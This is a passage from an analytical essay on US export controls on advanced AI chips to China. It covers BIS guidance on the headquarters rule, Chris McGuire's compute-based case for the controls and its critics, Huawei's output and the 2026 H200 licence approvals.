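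BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 additional countries because chips might reach China through them. It would presume approval for most buyers there, but not for local subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

A later regulation made the status of the headquarters rule uncertain. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for the most powerful chips almost everywhere in the world. BIS moved the part of the headquarters requirement covering those chips into another section of the regulations and made it part of the new worldwide requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so exporters could reasonably ask whether the headquarters requirement still applied to the most powerful chips. The question did not arise for weaker chips, because the part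 covering them had stayed where it was.

BIS took a year to settle the matter publicly. On 31 May 2026, it published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the headquarters requirement dated from November 2023 and still applied. BIS reasoned that it had stopped enforcing only what the Diffusion Rule later added. According to a wire report published by Michael West Media, *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026), the guidance appeared after a paper about the loophole had circulated in Washington.

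McGuire responded on X the same day. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) quotes the post, in which McGuire wrote that BIS's own "non-enforcement of certain export controls" had forced it to issue the statement. McGuire also pointed to a second gap, which the guidance left open. The government had required TSMC and other chip manufacturers to check more carefully whether an order for AI chips really came from a permitted customer, and Quartz (2026) reports that McGuire argued they no longer had to do so.

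Others disagreed about whether there had been a gap. Lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction. Nvidia said nothing had changed for it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter. But some Trump officials feared that Chinese companies had bought Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). In a June policy brief, FDD (2026) called the episode a failure of enforcement.

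BIS has the better legal argument, because its decision not to enforce the new parts of a regulation did not obviously cancel an older duty that the regulation had only moved. The critics have a stronger case on enforcement. BIS told data-centre operators acting in good faith that they could keep using their existing chips "until further notice", which it would have had little need to do if it had been confident that no unlicensed sales had taken place. The size of any such sales is unknown. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate in the hundreds of thousands, but it comes from one unnamed source.

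In November 2026 BIS replaced the disputed arrangement with a new rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restored the earlier licence requirements by country and added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS also used the headquarters test for a new purpose, requiring licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It limited how chip manufacturers can show that an order from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, which addresses at least part of the second gap McGuire had pointed out in May.

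## The aims McGuire gives for the rules, and the objections

In the Council on Foreign Relations interview with James Lindsay, McGuire based his case for the two rules on AI's potential to transform both the economy and the armed forces. He argued that because AI is advancing so fast, a larger lead brings more of the benefits, so the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China, the phrase Jake Sullivan used in September 2022. That means speeding up American AI as well as slowing China's, and export controls can only do the latter.

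### The argument from compute

To slow China down, the United States has to withhold an input to AI that China needs and cannot easily replace. McGuire goes through the inputs to find one. On talent, he says, China has four times as many people. Neither side is far ahead on algorithms, and American labs would happily hire the engineers of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. China has at least as much data, because its companies can use data from both inside and outside the national firewall. They are also quicker to turn AI into applications. Hardware is the only input where either side has a big edge, because China cannot make chips as good as America's, or nearly as many.

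An edge in hardware matters only if more compute, or total calculating power, makes AI better. McGuire says that models' capabilities have for years correlated closely with the compute used to train and run them. Since compute is roughly the number of chips times the performance of each, China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The controls therefore have to limit how many chips China can make, which is why McGuire calls the restrictions on chipmaking equipment the foundation of the policy.

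The last premise is that China will not soon make enough advanced chips on its own. McGuire grants that it has almost unlimited money and energy to spend on them. But China has not managed to copy the chipmaking machines, which have some 20,000 parts from suppliers all over the world. He thinks it is consistent to expect China to master everything else and still fail at this.

Lindsay pointed out that the argument assumes nobody will find a shortcut that needs much less compute. McGuire replied that anything was possible but that there were good reasons not to expect one. His list of inputs makes the policy seem vulnerable, because if China matches or beats the United States in everything except hardware, the whole American lead depends on hardware.

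### The bet on scaling

The argument from compute relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. In the 2026 CFR podcast, McGuire said that Biden's staff disagreed in 2021 and 2022 about whether the pattern would continue. Some were certain it would, while McGuire thought it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee". He said they all agreed that the return on the export controls would be very positive "no matter what".

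McGuire then explained why the policy was good if AI chips turned out to matter a lot, but not why it would have been good if they hadn't, which is harder to justify. American companies would still have lost sales, and without an AI boom they would have had fewer customers elsewhere to make up for those sales. According to The Wire China, Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent. Nvidia could absorb the controls because demand in the rest of the world grew even faster. The magazine also reports that the controls set off a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Without an AI boom, the United States would have faced that retaliation, and the strain with its allies, for a smaller benefit.

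The controls would have had some benefit even if AI had stopped improving, because powerful chips are also useful for designing weapons. The 2022 rule restricted supercomputers partly for that reason, but a much narrower rule could have served that purpose.

McGuire seems to have confused a bet worth making with one that pays off whichever way it turns out. He came close to conceding the difference in December 2025, the day after the Trump administration agreed to sell China a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. At the Council on Foreign Relations media briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, he said that the sale would be logical if AI proved not to be such a strategic technology. In that case, withholding the chips would not have been worth it. The bet paid off on this point, as scaling continued and by 2026 American AI companies were complaining that they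 could not get enough compute.

### Military and economic aims

BIS cited work on nuclear weapons as a reason for the rules in 2022, and McGuire gives other military reasons. On ChinaTalk he said that American forces can strike anywhere in the world within 24 hours partly because they have so much practice at logistics, and that AI could give a rival the same skill without the practice. He also expects AI to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and to steer swarms of drones. Thousands of drones constantly querying a model would need a lot of computing power during the fighting, as well as a good model beforehand.

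McGuire's aims are economic as well as military. When asked why America should hold back China's chip industry, he spoke of "all elements of the economy" before he mentioned national security. Rush Doshi, a colleague at CFR, said more bluntly at the December briefing that keeping chips from the Chinese military was only part of the purpose, and that the larger question was who would win the next industrial revolution. The economic aim does not seem to be an afterthought. Former officials told The Wire China that Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China generally.

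This is awkward for the US government, because the Chinese government says the United States uses export controls for economic ends. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told the magazine that the United States had consistently denied using them as economic leverage.

One of McGuire's answers is that the policy is old. The United States never let the Soviet Union have the best American supercomputers, and the few attempts at collaboration came with intrusive inspections. Such machines used to be rare and took specialists to build. Now Nvidia and its competitors sell "supercomputers in a box", and McGuire sees the chip controls as the same policy applied to a new product. The precedent shows that Washington guarded its computing power long before it worried about Chinese AI companies. It is less useful for judging the costs, since few civilian businesses wanted a Cold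 War supercomputer and a great many want AI chips. McGuire acknowledges this but thinks keeping the lead in computing power matters more.

He also answers that all the AI chips in China form one pool. If Chinese internet companies can buy American chips, China can reserve its own for the military, so a sale to a purely civilian customer still helps the military indirectly. This reasoning is sound as long as chips are scarce, but it leaves no practical difference between restricting China's military and restricting its economy.

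Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that the military justification was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". Ball thinks the Chinese military will get the chips it needs whether or not Nvidia can sell the H20 there, and that the controls are really about consumer and business uses of AI. McGuire's own reasoning partly supports this. He accepts that China could put military needs first and let commercial users go short, in which case the controls would affect the military later than the civilian economy, if at all. He expects the military to feel the shortage too as its needs grow.

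Nvidia's criticism goes further. A spokesperson told the magazine that commercial chip sales were no more of a threat than sales of jetliners or pickup trucks, and that Biden's controls had "enriched Huawei, without a single benefit in return". Nvidia wants the Chinese market back, and its comparison ignores the long history of controls on powerful computers. The point about Huawei is more serious, because a ban on Nvidia's chips leaves Chinese buyers with few alternatives to Huawei. McGuire would answer that Huawei can already sell every AI chip it can make. Beijing could guarantee those sales even if it let Nvidia's chips in, so the ban reduces China's computing power without creating much extra business for Huawei.

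McGuire also argues that security and Chinese prosperity are compatible, because Chinese companies could still use American AI models, or American chips in American-run data centres. The United States could cut off that access in a crisis, which it could not do with chips already in China.

### A fixed line

McGuire says that under Biden, the United States set a performance limit for chips and exported nothing above it to China. BIS lowered the limit in 2023, but did not raise it when Nvidia or Huawei released better chips. The gap between the chips American and Chinese companies could buy therefore grew with each new generation of American chips.

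The Trump administration has been more willing to raise the limit as Chinese technology improves, so that Nvidia can sell chips somewhat better than the best Chinese ones. McGuire says this gives Nvidia a "perverse" incentive to exaggerate what Huawei can do, because the better Huawei's chips appear to be, the better the chips Nvidia may sell. He and the host, Jordan Schneider, thought this explained why Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had described China as "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire said Beijing also spreads the idea that the controls are futile.

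Another weakness of a moving line is that it compares the quality of chips and ignores the quantity. Huawei might make a very good chip in small numbers, and Nvidia could then sell China an equally good one by the million. A fixed line also ignores quantity below its threshold, as the H20 showed, but Huawei's progress does not make that problem worse.

McGuire's position seems to depend mainly on how much compute China can produce. He told ChinaTalk that it would be "a different conversation" if China could meet its own demand with its own chips, but he doesn't think it can make anywhere near enough.

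### Mallaby's objections

Sebastian Mallaby, the CFR colleague who interviewed McGuire for the 2026 podcast, supported the controls in *The Washington Post* in 2022. He has had doubts since early 2025, when DeepSeek released an impressive model despite more than two years of controls.

McGuire said DeepSeek had not surprised him, because a developer could still build a fairly good model with relatively few chips. He had heard private guesses that the real cost was around $500 million, which a state-backed effort could afford. He said the controls were always meant to work gradually, like "boiling the frog". As leading models need more chips, staying six months behind becomes more expensive. McGuire also said that DeepSeek and Alibaba both report being short of compute.

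Almost any Chinese success fits this reply, because the real effect is always still to come. McGuire came closer to a prediction when he said it was "not impossible" that by 2027 or 2028 China would lack the compute to train a leading model in a reasonable time, provided the United States did not sell it many chips. There was no sign of this by July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best anywhere that users can download. Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American models, but McGuire did not take that at face value and cited a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

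Mallaby's next objection was smuggling. He had the impression that only about three people in the US government were checking goods bound for China. McGuire admitted the problem but said it did not make the strategy wrong. Whether he is right depends on how many chips get through, which nobody has established publicly. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December 2026 about how Nvidia's chips might have reached China and in what numbers. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) examined what the hearing had left unanswered.

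Renting computers was an even bigger gap because it was legal. McGuire said that DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's computers without breaking any law. Mallaby asked whether this loophole was bigger than the part of the policy that worked, and McGuire answered "I think yes", given how capable AI had become. People could once argue that the United States was better off if Chinese developers used computers it could switch off. Mallaby doubted that anyone could tell which computers to switch off if the customers hid behind front companies, and McGuire agreed that it was complicated.

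The rule of November 2026 addressed part of this. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had resigned that month and was soon reinstated. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply Chinese companies with compute above a threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives as a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 has about 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them:

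12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS normally drafts them. BIS described the target as data centres in third countries. The licence requirement applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so it does not obviously stop a Chinese company from renting chips that never left the United States. If it doesn't, much of what McGuire described to Mallaby is still legal.

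Mallaby also argued that a lead of three to six months was too short to matter much, because companies and armies take longer than that to put a new model to use. McGuire replied that a lead of 18 to 24 months would outweigh any Chinese advantage in applying AI, and that without the controls China would match the United States in technology and be faster at using it. But he had told Lindsay that a one-year American lead would amount to a tie if the Pentagon took a year to use a new system and China could do so at once. On the same assumptions, a six-month lead would leave the United States behind, so his case depends on the lead growing.

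America's short lead over China in AI is puzzling if compute matters as much as McGuire thinks. If leading models needed four times as much compute each year, a country with a twenty-fifth of America's compute would be more than two years behind, and China is much closer than that. Smuggled and rented chips presumably help, and China can concentrate its supply on a few companies. McGuire also mentioned distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and conceded that it becomes more useful to China as American models improve. He takes all this as a reason to tighten the controls, but it is also a reason to doubt that America's lead in AI will grow as the gap in chips widens.

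Mallaby's last objection was that by treating China as the adversary, the United States had given up the chance to work with it to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire said the administration had considered this and decided that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than having a large American lead. He also said that Beijing regards arms control as something Washington used to defeat the Soviet Union. Mallaby, who had just been to China, had found people there more open to discussing AI safety than this suggests. McGuire did not rule out limited cooperation, and recalled that the United States had quietly worked with Moscow on locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

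### Huawei's output

McGuire's expectation that the controls will have a greater effect over time depends heavily on Huawei's progress. On paper, its Ascend 910C was slightly worse than Nvidia's H100 of 2022, and Huawei's published plans included no better chip until the end of 2027. McGuire's estimates of how far ahead Nvidia's best chip will be in two years have ranged from 17 to 26 times.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Mallaby that the company's answer is to connect large numbers of weaker chips. McGuire accepts that this works. When he analysed the question in government, he assumed that China could combine chips with no loss, and still concluded that it could not make enough of them. On ChinaTalk he calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia. Even on fairly generous assumptions about how many would be faulty, making them would take 11 million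 silicon wafers a year, while TSMC's entire output is about 17 million.

Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. McGuire put Nvidia's output at about five million a year and thought that each of its chips might be ten times better by then, which gives Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute:

600,000 ÷ (5,000,000 × 10) = 1.2 per cent

In 2026 he told Mallaby that Huawei would probably reach 4 per cent on the most generous assumptions, with a chip about five times worse than Nvidia's best. That implies one Huawei chip for every five of Nvidia's, or about a million Huawei chips. The newer figure is more favourable to Huawei but leads to the same conclusion. Both figures are forecasts based on company plans and assumptions about factories, not counts of finished chips.

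### The H200 and the approvals of 2026

China's compute also depends on what the United States sells it. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow sales of the H200 and said it would take a 25 per cent fee. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. McGuire called the decision a "sea change" and said the chip was six times better than the best one available to China. That figure fits a comparison with the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there, but not with the 910C, which McGuire himself said was close to an H100 on paper. He added that the effect depended entirely on how many H200s went to China.

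In the 2026 podcast, McGuire did not think any H200s had reached China yet, and guessed that the administration had approved "probably fewer than people think". The first good evidence came on 19 November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some approved buyers only after BIS had granted their licences.

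EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". McGuire may therefore have been right about deliveries, but the approvals far exceeded what his guess suggested, perhaps because many came after he spoke. If most of the chips were H200s, they would add more compute than all 600,000 chips Huawei planned to make in 2026. BIS had told exporters in 2022 to expect a refusal for chips this powerful, but in the six months to May 2026 it approved about a quarter of the chips they asked to sell.
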